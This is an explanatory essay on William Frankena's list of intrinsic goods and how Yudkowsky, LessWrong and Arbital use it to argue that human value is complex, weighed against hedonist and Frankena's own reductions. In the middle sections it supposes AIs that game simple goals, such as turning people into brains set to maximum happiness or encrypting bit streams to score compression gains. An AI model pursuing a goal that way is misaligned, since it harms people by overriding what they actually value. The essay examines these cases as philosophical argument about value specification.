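# William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods as evidence for the complexity of human value

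## The list, its purpose in Frankena's book, and its path into writing about AI

William Frankena (1908–1994) was an American moral philosopher at the University of Michigan. In the second edition of his introductory textbook, *Ethics* (1973), he listed, in eighteen lines, things that philosophers have proposed as good in themselves, including life, pleasure, knowledge, love and freedom. He wanted a starting point for working out what makes a life good. Decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the list to argue that human values are too complicated for anyone to write into a machine as a simple goal. The same argument, with Frankena's list, appears on reference pages of two websites, LessWrong and Arbital.

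### Good in itself and good for something else

An intrinsic good is good in itself, apart from what it leads to, while an instrumental good is good only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that they get what they need, which may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something about which we can only say that it just is good, and that thing is an intrinsic good.

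Frankena drew finer distinctions than this. A stick that would make a good lever has utility. A visit to the dentist has extrinsic value, his term for instrumental value, though it is bad in itself. Paintings and beautiful landscapes have what he called inherent value, because looking at them is rewarding. The same thing can be good in several ways. Knowledge is useful and may also be worth having for its own sake, so showing that something is useful does not show that it lacks intrinsic value. He also distinguished all of these from moral goodness, which belongs to people, motives and deeds.

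The best-known theory of intrinsic value is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and that its pleasantness makes it good. Someone who thinks that every good thing is pleasant can still reject hedonism by denying that the pleasantness makes those things good. Hedonists disagree about whether some kinds of pleasure are better than others. John Stuart Mill thought they are, but Jeremy Bentham thought that only the quantity of pleasure counts, so that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

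Hedonism is a form of monism about value, the view that there is one basic kind of intrinsic good. Pluralists hold that there are several, and that they do not reduce to one another. Because of how Frankena came to write down his list of goods, it is not quite a statement of pluralism, although its length makes it look like one.

### Two ways of arguing about the good

The list appears in the fifth chapter, on intrinsic value and the good life. Frankena thought moral philosophy had to address this subject because judging whether an act is right requires considering whether its results are good or bad, and that requires some view of what a good result is.

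Philosophers had argued about intrinsic value in two ways, one of which begins with psychology. Eudoxus, Epicurus and Mill reasoned that pleasure is the good because pleasure is what everyone ultimately desires. G. E. Moore and others objected that facts about what people want don't establish what is good. Frankena thought this objection did not apply to Mill, who had not claimed to offer a logical proof. He also pointed out that a hedonist can make the argument valid by adding the premise that what people desire as an end, and only that, is good as an end.

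It remains doubtful whether people desire only pleasure. Aristotle agreed that the good is what we all aim at, but he thought we aim at excellent activity, and that pleasure is the satisfaction we feel on achieving it. The Stoics ranked moral excellence highest, Augustine and Aquinas God, Nietzsche power, and F. H. Bradley self-realization. Frankena said that choosing among these theories would take "a good deal of psychology and some metaphysics", and he declined to attempt it.

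Frankena rested his case on the other kind of argument, which he found in Plato, Henry Sidgwick, Moore and W. D. Ross. These writers deny that a thing is good because people desire it. They review the sorts of things we seem to take as ends and ask which of them hold up under inspection. Frankena wanted the review to be reflective and to consider each thing apart from its consequences and moral implications. The question, roughly, was "What sorts of things is it rational to desire for their own sakes?" Sidgwick, Moore and Ross believed that they were intuiting self-evident truths when they answered it, but Frankena thought the method did not require that belief.

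For this kind of inspection, Moore imagined a thing existing entirely alone and asked whether its existence would be good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Applied to hedonism, the test compares a world containing only pleasure with one that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. A hedonist must prefer the world of pure pleasure, which Moore found absurd. A determined hedonist can accept that consequence, and Frankena would have granted as much. He wrote in his preface that an opponent can always stand pat, and that his arguments were invitations to see which position seems most reasonable.

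### The eighteen lines

So Frankena printed a list of "candidates", things that some or all of these reviewers had considered. He left them unsorted, though he noted that some authors divide them into groups such as biological, mental and social goods. A rough sorting makes them easier to take in.

Two of the lines concern being alive and well. One is life, consciousness and activity, and the other is health and strength. Two more concern feeling good. The first is pleasures and satisfactions, though Frankena left open whether all kinds count or only certain ones. The second is happiness, contentment and beatitude, or supreme blessedness. Four more concern truth and beauty, and here Frankena listed both the thing and the experience of it: truth; knowledge, true opinion, understanding and wisdom; beauty, harmony and proportion in the objects one contemplates; and aesthetic experience.

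Another four items concern morality and other people: virtue; mutual affection, which includes love, friendship and cooperation; justice in how goods and evils are distributed; and, last on the list, reputation, honour and the esteem of others. The remaining six concern the shape and conduct of a life: harmony and proportion; power and the experience of achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; and adventure and novelty.

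Frankena added that the items overlap and that more could be added. The number eighteen therefore reflects how the items are grouped, not how many separate values there are, and it deserves little weight. Love and friendship share a line while happiness and pleasure have one each, and a different grouping might have produced fifteen lines or twenty-five. Religious goods have no line of their own, although Frankena acknowledged that many people rank them highest of all. He gave them none because they presuppose the existence of God, a question he could not settle in that book. He suggested that the communion with God prized by Augustine and Aquinas would come under knowledge and mutual love.

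### What the reviewers kept

The same kind of review had led different philosophers to very different results. Nicolai Hartmann kept everything, while others made shorter lists, the oldest of which is the triad of truth, goodness and beauty. Moore's list has certain pleasures, beauty, aesthetic experience, knowledge and personal affection. Ross's is similar but drops beauty and adds the moral virtues and the distribution of happiness according to what people deserve. He also ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. In the *Philebus*, Plato described the good life as a mixture of five ingredients, which he ranked in this order: measure and moderation; proportion and beauty; mind and wisdom; the sciences and arts with true opinion; and the pure pleasures of the soul.

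Sidgwick argued that only desirable experiences, or states of consciousness, can be good in themselves, and that they are desirable only so far as they contain pleasure. So a philosopher can consider the candidates one at a time, as Frankena recommends, and still conclude that hedonism is true. The length of the list reflects how many answers people have proposed, but does not by itself establish how many are right or whether several describe the same good. Frankena's own view was between Sidgwick's single good and a list of wholly separate goods, since he kept every item in a qualified sense but traced their goodness to one or two shared features.

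The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the list among the most comprehensive anyone has suggested, and says that almost any philosopher who has addressed the question will find their answer represented on it. A list can cover philosophical opinion this well without being correct. The entry adds that one could presumably draw up a matching list of intrinsic evils. It also points out that some philosophers find intrinsic value in untouched wildernesses or in animal species, neither of which is on the list.

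According to the encyclopedia, Frankena might reply that such goods are already on his list by implication. His own scheme makes this reply awkward, because he counted things of natural beauty as inherently good, meaning good because the sight of them rewards the person looking. A forest has that kind of value when it has visitors, but those who defend untouched wilderness typically mean that it would have value even with nobody there.

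### From the textbook to writing about AI

Frankena published the first edition of *Ethics* in 1963. In the preface to the second edition, he wrote that his changes to the fifth chapter included additional material on the good life, but he didn't say whether the list was part of it. Later writers cite the second edition, and a recent version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry locates the list on pages 87 and 88.

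The book had entered the AI literature by 2011, when it was the only work of academic moral philosophy among the nine references in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011). "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for the problem of ensuring that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent machine turns out well for us. He wrote that people who first hear of the problem tend either to propose a simple design as the solution or to dismiss the idea of constraining our creations. He thought the problem could be solved, but not simply, and that a wise strategy would have the machine learn human values in detail. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on the implications of evolved values for AI, cites Yudkowsky's 2011 work and two others for the claim that values are intrinsically complex.

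Yudkowsky had reached his pluralism without Frankena's help. In an online essay of 2007 he argued that his values do not come down to happiness, and he gave a short list of his own: art, science, love, lust, freedom, friendship. Frankena's name does not appear in the essay, so it is a mistake to cite it as a source for the eighteen lines. (Lust, at any rate, has no line in Frankena.)

Reference pages quote the list in full. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on a discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his work, uses it to support the thesis that human values do not compress into a few simple rules. Arbital's article of the same name also quotes it. Arbital was a site of explanatory articles, many of them about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people would want. Its article offers the list as an "intuition pump", a prompt for the reader's intuition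 rather than a proof. LessWrong now hosts the Arbital version, last updated in April 2016. A companion page edited by Yudkowsky, *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, followed in June 2016 and contains little more than the quotation.

The editors of the LessWrong and Arbital pages, or someone they copied from, most likely took the list from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because both pages have the same three changes to Frankena's text. Frankena wrote "true opinion" and put each line of the list on its own row. The encyclopedia, which was printing the list by 2004, joined the rows with semicolons, added "and" before the last one and changed "opinion" to "opinions". Yudkowsky could still have read the book as well.

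The terminology also changed as the list passed into writing about AI. Frankena's list is of intrinsic goods, which are things worth wanting for their own sake, but the title of the companion page uses the term "terminal values". Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* introduces the pair as the formal version of the ordinary distinction between ends and means. In AI writing, a terminal value is whatever an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not it is worth wanting. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have paperclips as a terminal value, but no one would conclude that paperclips are good in themselves.

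LessWrong and Arbital both introduce the list as things that "many cultures and people seem to value" for their own sake. Frankena did not make this claim about people. His review does start from what "we" seem to take as ends, so the two descriptions are somewhat similar. But the writers he names as reviewers are Plato, Sidgwick, Moore, Ross and Hartmann, who do not represent a cross-section of cultures, and he was reporting what they had considered as answers to a question about what is rational to desire. His first chapter had already separated normative questions like this one from the description of people's actual moralities, which he assigned to anthropologists, historians, psychologists and sociologists. He used "Knowledge is good" there as an example of a normative judgment.

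Frankena was cautious when he discussed what everyone finds good. He wrote that even if everyone found all the items on the list good to some extent, people would probably still rank and arrange them differently, and he cited the anthropologist Ruth Benedict as someone who thought the variation went deeper. A few pages before the list, he complained that the word "values" blurs the difference between being good and being thought good. The claim on the two reference pages may well be true, and it may even be more useful than Frankena's for an argument about what a machine would have to learn from people. But it would have to be supported by studies of people, and Frankena's chapter contains none.

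## The case that the list shows human value to be complex

### A pill that replaces discovery

The argument begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, which Yudkowsky recalls in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, his 2007 essay on why his values do not reduce to happiness. Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing, because taking them would be far more fun than doing the work. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. Stock seemed genuinely surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky.

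If happiness were the only thing worth having, Yudkowsky would be turning down a better life. He explained that he values the discovery as well as the joy it brings. But he did not think lifeless objects have value on their own. For example, he considered a screensaver worthless if it makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever sees them. He concluded that full value requires both an objective part, such as a real discovery, and a subjective part, such as a person's joy in making it.

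He applied the same reasoning to love and freedom. He would be disturbed if people retreated into a holodeck, a perfectly convincing simulated world, and fell in love with mindless characters, even if they never found out. He would refuse to enter one himself, even with a second pill to make him forget where he was. He also cares whether people reach their state of mind through their own efforts or because an outside power arranged it. He concludes that he has many terminal values, none of them strictly reducible to anything else.

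A hedonist might reply that Yudkowsky refuses the pill only because refusing makes him happier. Yudkowsky answers that a choice can make someone happier without happiness being the only reason for it. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing will feel less pain, but may mainly want to finish the piece. To reduce all value to happiness, the hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts, not just that it is usually the most important. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* he adds the case of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She was trying to bring about a future in which her son is alive. A philosopher may say that she acted for the feeling of importance she attached to her decision, but that feeling is part of making the decision, not the outcome she was aiming for.

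The pill case rests on intuition, and Stock's intuition differed from Yudkowsky's. People who share Yudkowsky's have a good reason to deny that happiness is all that matters, but they can't infer from the case how many other things matter. A single formula, "enjoying what is real", would cover the pill, the holodeck and the screensaver. Frankena's list seems to offer a way to argue that many things matter besides happiness, not just one.

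### Testing whether the items reduce to each other

Arbital's article on the complexity of value starts by noting that the list has more than one item. That is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can lengthen a list by splitting its items. An older LessWrong wiki entry emphasizes the "etc." at the end as a sign that a great many values may be missing. The "etc." probably belongs only to the last line, about reputation and esteem, because the line on happiness has one too. But Frankena did write that more items could be added, which still supports the entry's point.

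Whether the items reduce to each other matters more. People often claim that they do, for example that we want freedom because it makes us happy, or knowledge because it is useful. Arbital tests such claims by looking for a third alternative. If we want freedom only because it makes us happy, we should stop wanting it once something else makes us happier.

The test relies on how means and ends work in a simple model of decision. Yudkowsky's example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* is deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. She has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. The drug has no utility of its own. If the person deciding came to believe that penicillin causes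 pneumonia, they would no longer have a reason to give it, even though the utilities would be the same.

An AI whose only goal is to maximize happiness would value freedom, like the penicillin, only as a means. If the AI is weak and can only leave people as they are or give them slightly more freedom, which makes them slightly happier, it will give them more freedom. A powerful AI could instead produce a huge number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. This would create far more happiness, so the AI would choose it and freedom would disappear. Anyone who thinks this outcome is wrong must value freedom, or something else that is missing from it, for more than the happiness it brings.

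The editors think another reduction, from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, also fails. He proposed that an AI should seek to get better and better at compressing the data from its senses, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score well more easily by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, so that they look random, and then reveal the keys. Each revealed key would produce a large gain in compression without any science or art.

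This is a good test, and it defeats many casual claims that one value is merely a means to another. But it depends on how we react to the outcome, and a committed hedonist can look at the brains set to maximum happiness and approve. The editors also work through only one pair, freedom and happiness, and assume the rest would go the same way. Most importantly, the test concerns means and ends, and values can reduce in other ways. Even if neither friendship nor beauty is a means to the other, both might be good for the same reason, as Frankena himself came close to saying.

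### Items with no simple definition

The article also argues that even if we cared about only one item on the list, we might be unable to define it simply, because many of the words cover both valuable and worthless things. Frankena's wording allows for this. He wrote of pleasures "of all or certain kinds" and knowledge "of various kinds" without saying which. Novelty has the same problem, since random static on a screen is always new, but nobody wants to watch it for long.

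Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a human in a holodeck. The programmer then says that it is important to believe what is true and to have real relationships, and the AI asks what a good human relationship is.

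Each time, the programmer has to supply a fact about what people want that did not follow from the earlier ones. The editors conclude that writing out a rule for worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, which they consider impossible. (Programs do recognize cats, but they learn to do it from examples.)

They call this "a very bad example" that may still give an important intuition, and their caution is justified. The dialogue is persuasive about the first few corrections, but it stops at the question about relationships, and they assume for the sake of argument that the questions would go on and on. A critic could suppose that one or two general principles, such as requiring experiences to be of real things, would let the AI answer most of the remaining questions itself.

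### What "complex" means

"Complex" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who introduced it independently in the 1960s, and explains that any universal computer gives roughly the same measure. A programming language with a built-in command for "happiness" would shorten the program for happiness only by moving the length into the definition of the command.

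An object can look complex in this sense without being so. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the example of the digits of π, which seem to have no pattern even though a short program generates them. There is also no general procedure for calculating an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Someone could refute the claim that value is complex by producing a short program for it, but our failure to find one would not prove that none exists. So the miscellaneous look of Frankena's list is only weak evidence that value is complex in this sense.

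Arbital's editors defend a thesis about an AI that must be complete once its programmers have finished it, with no further data from humans. They hold that such an AI will do acceptably right things only if its goals contain a large amount of information. Frankena's list, they say, does not fit on one page of Python code. The thesis does not cover an AI that learns what people want from examples, or asks them when it is unsure.

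They present this as a step beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, even one as simple as making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis alone would not make a good AI hard to build, because the right goal might have turned out to be about as easy to write down as the goal of making diamonds.

The editors also restrict the thesis to methods that developers could acceptably use. They consider a very small program that finds human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. If such a program exists, human values have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the measure depends only on a program's length, not on its running time or the harm it causes. The editors set the program aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing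 power and would mistreat the minds it created. This restriction makes their thesis more practical than the claim in the older LessWrong entry, which attributes high Kolmogorov complexity to human values without limiting the methods.

Even complex values may not require a long list of goals for an AI. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, imagines an alien that has all the values of a typical human plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter arranged for pleasure. Until that becomes possible, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If the alien passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the future will be simple, although the alien's values are as complex as ours.

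Dai thought that many human desires can be satisfied with modest resources and that, like the alien, we might have only a few that would still require more once we had a galaxy's worth. If so, programmers could get us almost everything we want by giving an AI just those few desires, possibly by hand.

This works only if values add together. If they multiply, an AI that ignores freedom will produce nothing of value no matter how much happiness it creates. The pill case suggests that at least some values interact, since Yudkowsky thinks full value requires both the discovery and the joy. Dai was unsure whether our values are like the alien's and offered the idea as a possibility worth investigating.

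### The counting argument

Arbital's editors admit that they cannot refute every proposal for a simple principle of human value one by one. Their general reason to expect that no simple principle captures human value is that most long strings of data cannot be made much shorter.

There are too few short programs to produce every string. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven possible shorter programs: four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string. Each program produces at most one string, so at least one of the eight has no program shorter than itself.

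The shortage becomes severe for larger savings. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs more than 10 bits shorter than that is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the general result that fewer than one string in 2^c can be compressed by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one string in 1,024 (2^10) can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

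According to Arbital, fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. That saves ten bytes, or 80 bits, so the right figure is about one in 2^80, or roughly one in a million billion billion. Arbital's figure appears to be the one for a saving of ten bits. The statement is still true, but it makes compression look far easier than it is, so correcting it strengthens Arbital's argument.

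The argument's weakness is that it covers strings picked at random. Human values are not a random draw from all possible values, because evolution and culture shaped them. Evolution may lean towards simple results in some cases. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that random mutations are strongly biased towards forms with short descriptions. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) explains the idea with clusters of proteins. A symmetrical cluster takes less information to describe, so random mutation is more likely to produce it. This work concerns molecules and computer-generated shapes, and its relevance to human motives is unknown, but it illustrates why the products of evolution cannot be treated as random.

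The argument also conflicts with the Arbital article's contrast between values and factual reasoning. Its editors think factual reasoning has a simple core, which is a preference for simpler hypotheses and for hypotheses that match the evidence. In their view, this is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees and avoid snakes could later work out how planets move. They say values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well on several moral problems may fail on an unfamiliar one. But if counting strings were enough to show that values have no simple core, it would show the same about factual reasoning, so the difference between the two must have another basis.

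The count is perhaps best understood as a point about the burden of proof. Someone who picks a simple principle arbitrarily and claims that it captures all of human value is very unlikely to be right. But hedonists give reasons for thinking that pleasure is what makes things good, and the count has no bearing on whether those reasons are sound.

### Why evolution might leave many drives

Yudkowsky's better reason for expecting complexity comes from how evolution works. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he starts from the fact that natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Humans do not have this fitness as their goal. We invented condoms, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

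In principle, a creature could want only to spread its genes, and eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no offspring. But planning this way takes a great deal of knowledge, and the brains of our distant ancestors could not do it. An animal eating sugary food in autumn can't work out that the food will build up fat, that the fat will help it survive the winter, and that survival will let it mate in spring. Evolution instead made more immediate things rewarding, such as the taste of an apple.

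Animals therefore evolved separate rewards for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances, discovering important truths and having sex. Yudkowsky writes that the single goal of genetic fitness "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they used the ability to get more of the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with a single desire for genetic fitness would have meant rebuilding the brain from scratch, which evolution does not do.

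This explains why a simple process could leave us wanting many separate things, without assuming that values are random. It fits some items on Frankena's list well, including love, knowledge, novelty and the esteem of others, but not every evolved drive corresponds to an intrinsic good. A taste for sugar is clearly an evolved drive, yet nobody has proposed sugar as good in itself. People also have drives they would rather be without, such as a weakness for gambling, so a complicated set of drives could leave a much simpler set of values once someone has thought about which ones to keep. The older LessWrong entry allows for this, calling it coherent to suppose that only some values are morally relevant and that those are few enough to manage.

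The list supports only part of the argument. It reminds readers of things they care about, and most who apply the third-alternative test to those things will probably find that they care about more than happiness. To conclude that a good set of goals must contain a large amount of information, they must also assume that no one or two shared features make all the items good, that telling the valuable forms from the worthless ones takes many separate facts, and that most of this complexity would survive reflection. The evolutionary account makes these assumptions more plausible, but the list provides no evidence for them.

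Arbital similarly concedes that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what sort of property goodness is. It mentions reflective equilibrium as one candidate, according to which the right values are roughly those we would hold after bringing our principles and particular judgments into agreement.

### The list as a fixed point

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* proposes such a metaethics and uses the list differently. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you might bring the lemonade, because you expect they would want it if they knew what you know. According to the theory, the right thing to do is what our own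 way of making decisions would arrive at after such improvements.

The theory has to allow that we can be wrong about what is good, which raises the question of whether we could be wrong about everything. Arbital argues that the things on Frankena's list all seem reasonably good, and that we could not be so mistaken that "make as many paperclips as possible" is the only correct entry. The page compares this to counting apples. People sometimes miscount, and most could not define a number, but they can still be sure that the number of apples on the table is not a paperclip.

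Extrapolation therefore starts from the list and everything else we currently value, then adds the arguments that might change our minds. It has to exclude anything that would change our minds without being a good argument, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that effectively hacks the brain. Meanwhile, we still value the things on the list.

This requires much less of the list than the argument for complexity does. Only some of the items need to be good, and they don't have to be irreducible or hard to define. A hedonist could agree, since pleasure and happiness are both on the list, and still expect reflection to remove everything else. None of this would sway a machine whose only goal was paperclips, and Arbital does not suggest otherwise. The machine would not disagree with us about what is right, but would still do whatever led to the most paperclips.

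## The case that the goods reduce to a few principles

### Satisfaction and excellence

After printing the list, Frankena decided that every item could stay, provided that what is good in itself is the experience of the thing and not the thing. Truth on its own is not an intrinsic good, since some truths may never be known to anyone, but knowing a truth can be. Likewise, the good is in contemplating beauty or experiencing a just distribution. Aristotle had noted that people can be virtuous while asleep, when nothing of intrinsic value is going on, so Frankena located the good of virtue in acting virtuously and having morally good emotions.

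He sided with Sidgwick on this experience condition. Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to make nature beautiful if no one could ever contemplate it, a passage Moore quotes in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* to attack it. Yudkowsky reaches much the same verdict as Sidgwick about the screensaver in a closed room.

Frankena then asked what makes these experiences good, and found two features. One is satisfactoriness, his word for a family that includes pleasure, happiness, contentment and beatitude. He thought using "pleasure" for the whole family was like using "red" for all the colours. The other is excellence, or meeting, to some degree, a standard proper to the activity. Gymnasts and historians enjoy what they do, but they are also trying to do it well, and he thought their skill or success adds to the value of the experience. He supported this with a comparison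 he found in Plato, Moore, Ross and others. If two experiences are equally satisfying but only one contains knowledge or harmony, the one that does seems better. He called the argument plausible but not conclusive.

Nothing is good in itself unless it is satisfying in some way, and without enjoyment even knowledge and power are "cold, bare, and valueless". Enjoyment is also enough by itself to make an experience good, as when someone enjoys a sharp cheese, unless a defect cancels it. Excellence makes a satisfying experience better, and a defect makes it worse. Malicious pleasure, for example, is good as pleasure, but the malice may make the whole experience bad.

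The possibility that the goods share a common feature is a more serious threat to the argument from the list than the claim that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. Arbital's third-alternative test cannot rule out a shared feature because it concerns only means and ends.

But the reduction is incomplete, because Frankena set aside the items that concern the form of a good life. He did not say exactly which items these are, but his discussion of form mentions harmony, adventure and novelty, freedom, and self-expression, and suggests that love may belong there too, which would make five of the eighteen lines. Form includes both the pattern of a life and the attitude in which a person lives it. For pattern, Plato wanted harmony, D. H. Parker wanted unity in variety, balance, rhythm and hierarchy, and A. N. Whitehead wanted novelty and adventure to alternate with continuity and tradition.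 For attitude, Whitehead favoured reverence, and Frankena added autonomy, rationality and objectivity. Someone could try to treat a good pattern as the excellence proper to a whole life, but that standard would have to settle everything on which Plato, Parker and Whitehead differ.

Frankena also did not think that the two features yield a formula. Beatitude and contentment differ in kind and can't be measured in a common unit, so he concluded that a purely quantitative calculus of intrinsic value is impossible. The standards of excellence also differ: beauty for art, truth for inquiry, bodily skill for athletics, and rightness for conduct. He left people to find their own best mixture, largely through experience and reflection, with help from the wise.

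### The case for stopping at pleasure

A hedonist will say that Frankena should have kept only pleasure on his list. Sidgwick makes the strongest classical case for this view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He begins by granting that a man may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction, or poverty and freedom to luxurious servitude. Such a man prefers a relation between his mind and something outside it, rather than a feeling. If he later learned that his "truth" was false, he would think his preference had been mistaken, whereas no later discovery could overturn a choice between two passing feelings.

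Sidgwick then asks whether a preference of this sort survives reflection. He thinks that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we give to truth or freedom only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He adds that people commonly praise these ideals roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. They honour science most when it proves fruitful, and he thinks hardly anyone would still want freedom if they were certain it had no tendency to make people happier. Even with virtue, he argues, we use happiness to decide how far to encourage it when moral fanaticism makes people miserable.

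He also explains why hedonism seems wrong to so many people. People get some pleasures only if they want something other than pleasure. Someone who helps others only for the pleasure of helping will miss that pleasure, because it depends on caring about them. So a hedonist has good reason to let people pursue truth, beauty and freedom for their own sakes. This is the best hedonist reply to the argument from Frankena's list, because if Sidgwick is right, a review of the things we seem to take as ends would produce a long list even if only pleasure were good in itself.

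Finally, Sidgwick argues that we have to choose between truth and beauty, and between either of them and preventing pain, which seems to require a common standard. He could find no systematic standard except happiness. Frankena treats satisfactions as incommensurable, so his account lacks such a standard.

The challenge shows that hedonism would be convenient, but convenience isn't evidence of truth. In *Value Theory*, Hurka agrees that a theory should unify its values where it can, but not by ignoring values that seem compelling. He doubts that all values reduce to one. The cool-hour argument also has a gap. Even if knowledge that nobody enjoys is worthless, enjoyment with knowledge may still be better than the same enjoyment without it. Satisfaction may be necessary without being all that counts, as Frankena holds.

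In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, Sprigge gives a later argument that does not depend on what common sense praises. Sprigge holds that any property that is objectively good in itself must be "magnetic for the will", meaning that believing something would have it must necessarily tend to make us want that thing. Sprigge argues that only pleasure and pain affect the will in this way. We find it absurd that a species could anticipate both but be drawn to pain and repelled by pleasure. Other people's pleasures attract us only weakly, but Sprigge attributes this partly to our failure to fully grasp that they are real.

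This is a good argument that pleasure is one intrinsic good. The claim that it is the only one rests on what Sprigge himself can imagine. When he tries to imagine value in anything else, the thing always seems to have an appeal that only pleasure could have. Yudkowsky would presumably report that he can imagine discovery having value apart from pleasure, and the argument gives him little reason to distrust that report.

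In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble concedes that few philosophers now accept hedonism. Bramble bases the defense on the "experience requirement" that nothing can benefit or harm us unless it affects our experience. Frankena accepted a similar requirement without becoming a hedonist. The requirement rules out goods that never affect anyone's experience, but hedonists need a further argument to show that pleasantness is the only aspect of experience that matters.

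Some readers have made the hedonist objection against particular items on the list. *Rock bottom terminal value*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's use of the list, argues that even life and consciousness are instrumental, because its author wants them only for the sake of happiness or flourishing and would not want an existence of pure misery. Frankena could agree about the misery, since he thought nothing is good without some satisfaction. But life could still be valued for its own sake even if it must contain some satisfaction to be good, just as people may go to a concert for the music even if they would not sit in an unheated hall to hear it.

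The mother who dies saving her son is also a problem for the post's view, since she will not live to enjoy the result. The post answers that she judges a world in which he lives to be "more flourishing". But if "flourishing" covers whatever outcome a person judges best, everyone aims at it by definition, and the single value is just a name for all the others. The post acknowledges that finding one basic value would not let us derive the rest precisely.

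### Three verdicts on the pill

These views disagree about the pill that simulates the joy of discovery. For a hedonist, the pill is better for the person taking it if it is more fun and has no bad effects later. Sidgwick would also count what everyone else loses when a scientist stops working, but that reason no longer applies if someone else would make the discovery anyway. He would describe Yudkowsky's refusal to take the pill as a preference for a relation to the truth, and would expect that preference to fade on calm reflection.

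On Frankena's view, the joy from the pill is good in itself, but the person taking it has exercised no skill and learned nothing, so a real discovery that brought equal joy would be better. His theory doesn't settle whether the discovery would still be better if the pill brought far more joy, because he denied that value is proportional to satisfaction and didn't specify how much satisfaction would make up for a given lack of excellence.

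Frankena's experience condition also raises a difficulty. A pill might give someone a false memory of making a discovery that feels exactly like a true memory. If "experience" means only how things feel, Frankena has no reason to prefer the real discovery. He probably meant more than that, since he wrote of knowledge of the truth, and a false belief is not knowledge however it feels. On this reading, he agreed with Sidgwick that only experiences are good in themselves but kept the link to the outside world that Sidgwick had removed.

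Yudkowsky also wants both the discovery and the joy, but he counts discovery as one of many separate ends. Frankena thinks discovery is good because it is both excellent and enjoyed, just as a well-played match is.

The holodeck is a harder case for Frankena's explanation. Someone in a simulated world can still prove a real theorem, and the proof meets the standard for proofs. But someone who falls in love with a mindless character is missing something, and to explain what, Frankena would need a standard of excellence for love that requires another mind to love back. He could add one, but if he adds a standard each time we notice something valuable, "excellence" no longer explains much about our values.

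### Short theories and short specifications

A theory that takes few words to state may still take a lot of information to apply. "Excellence by the appropriate standard" is like a built-in command for "happiness" in a programming language, because both rely on a definition given elsewhere. For excellence, that definition has to cover what makes a proof sound, a dive clean or a friend loyal. If these standards have nothing in common except that we call them standards, Frankena's theory has moved the detail into the standards without reducing it.

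A shorter account would need a general rule that generates the particular standards. Hurka offers part of one. Knowledge and achievement both match a mind with the world, since knowing something means having a belief that fits the world, and achieving something means making the world fit a goal. Many writers think both are worth more when they extend across times and places and organize many smaller items, as a physical law explains many events and a life plan directs many acts. The virtues can also be unified as fitting attitudes to other goods and evils. Benevolence, for example, is caring about other people's pleasure for its own sake.

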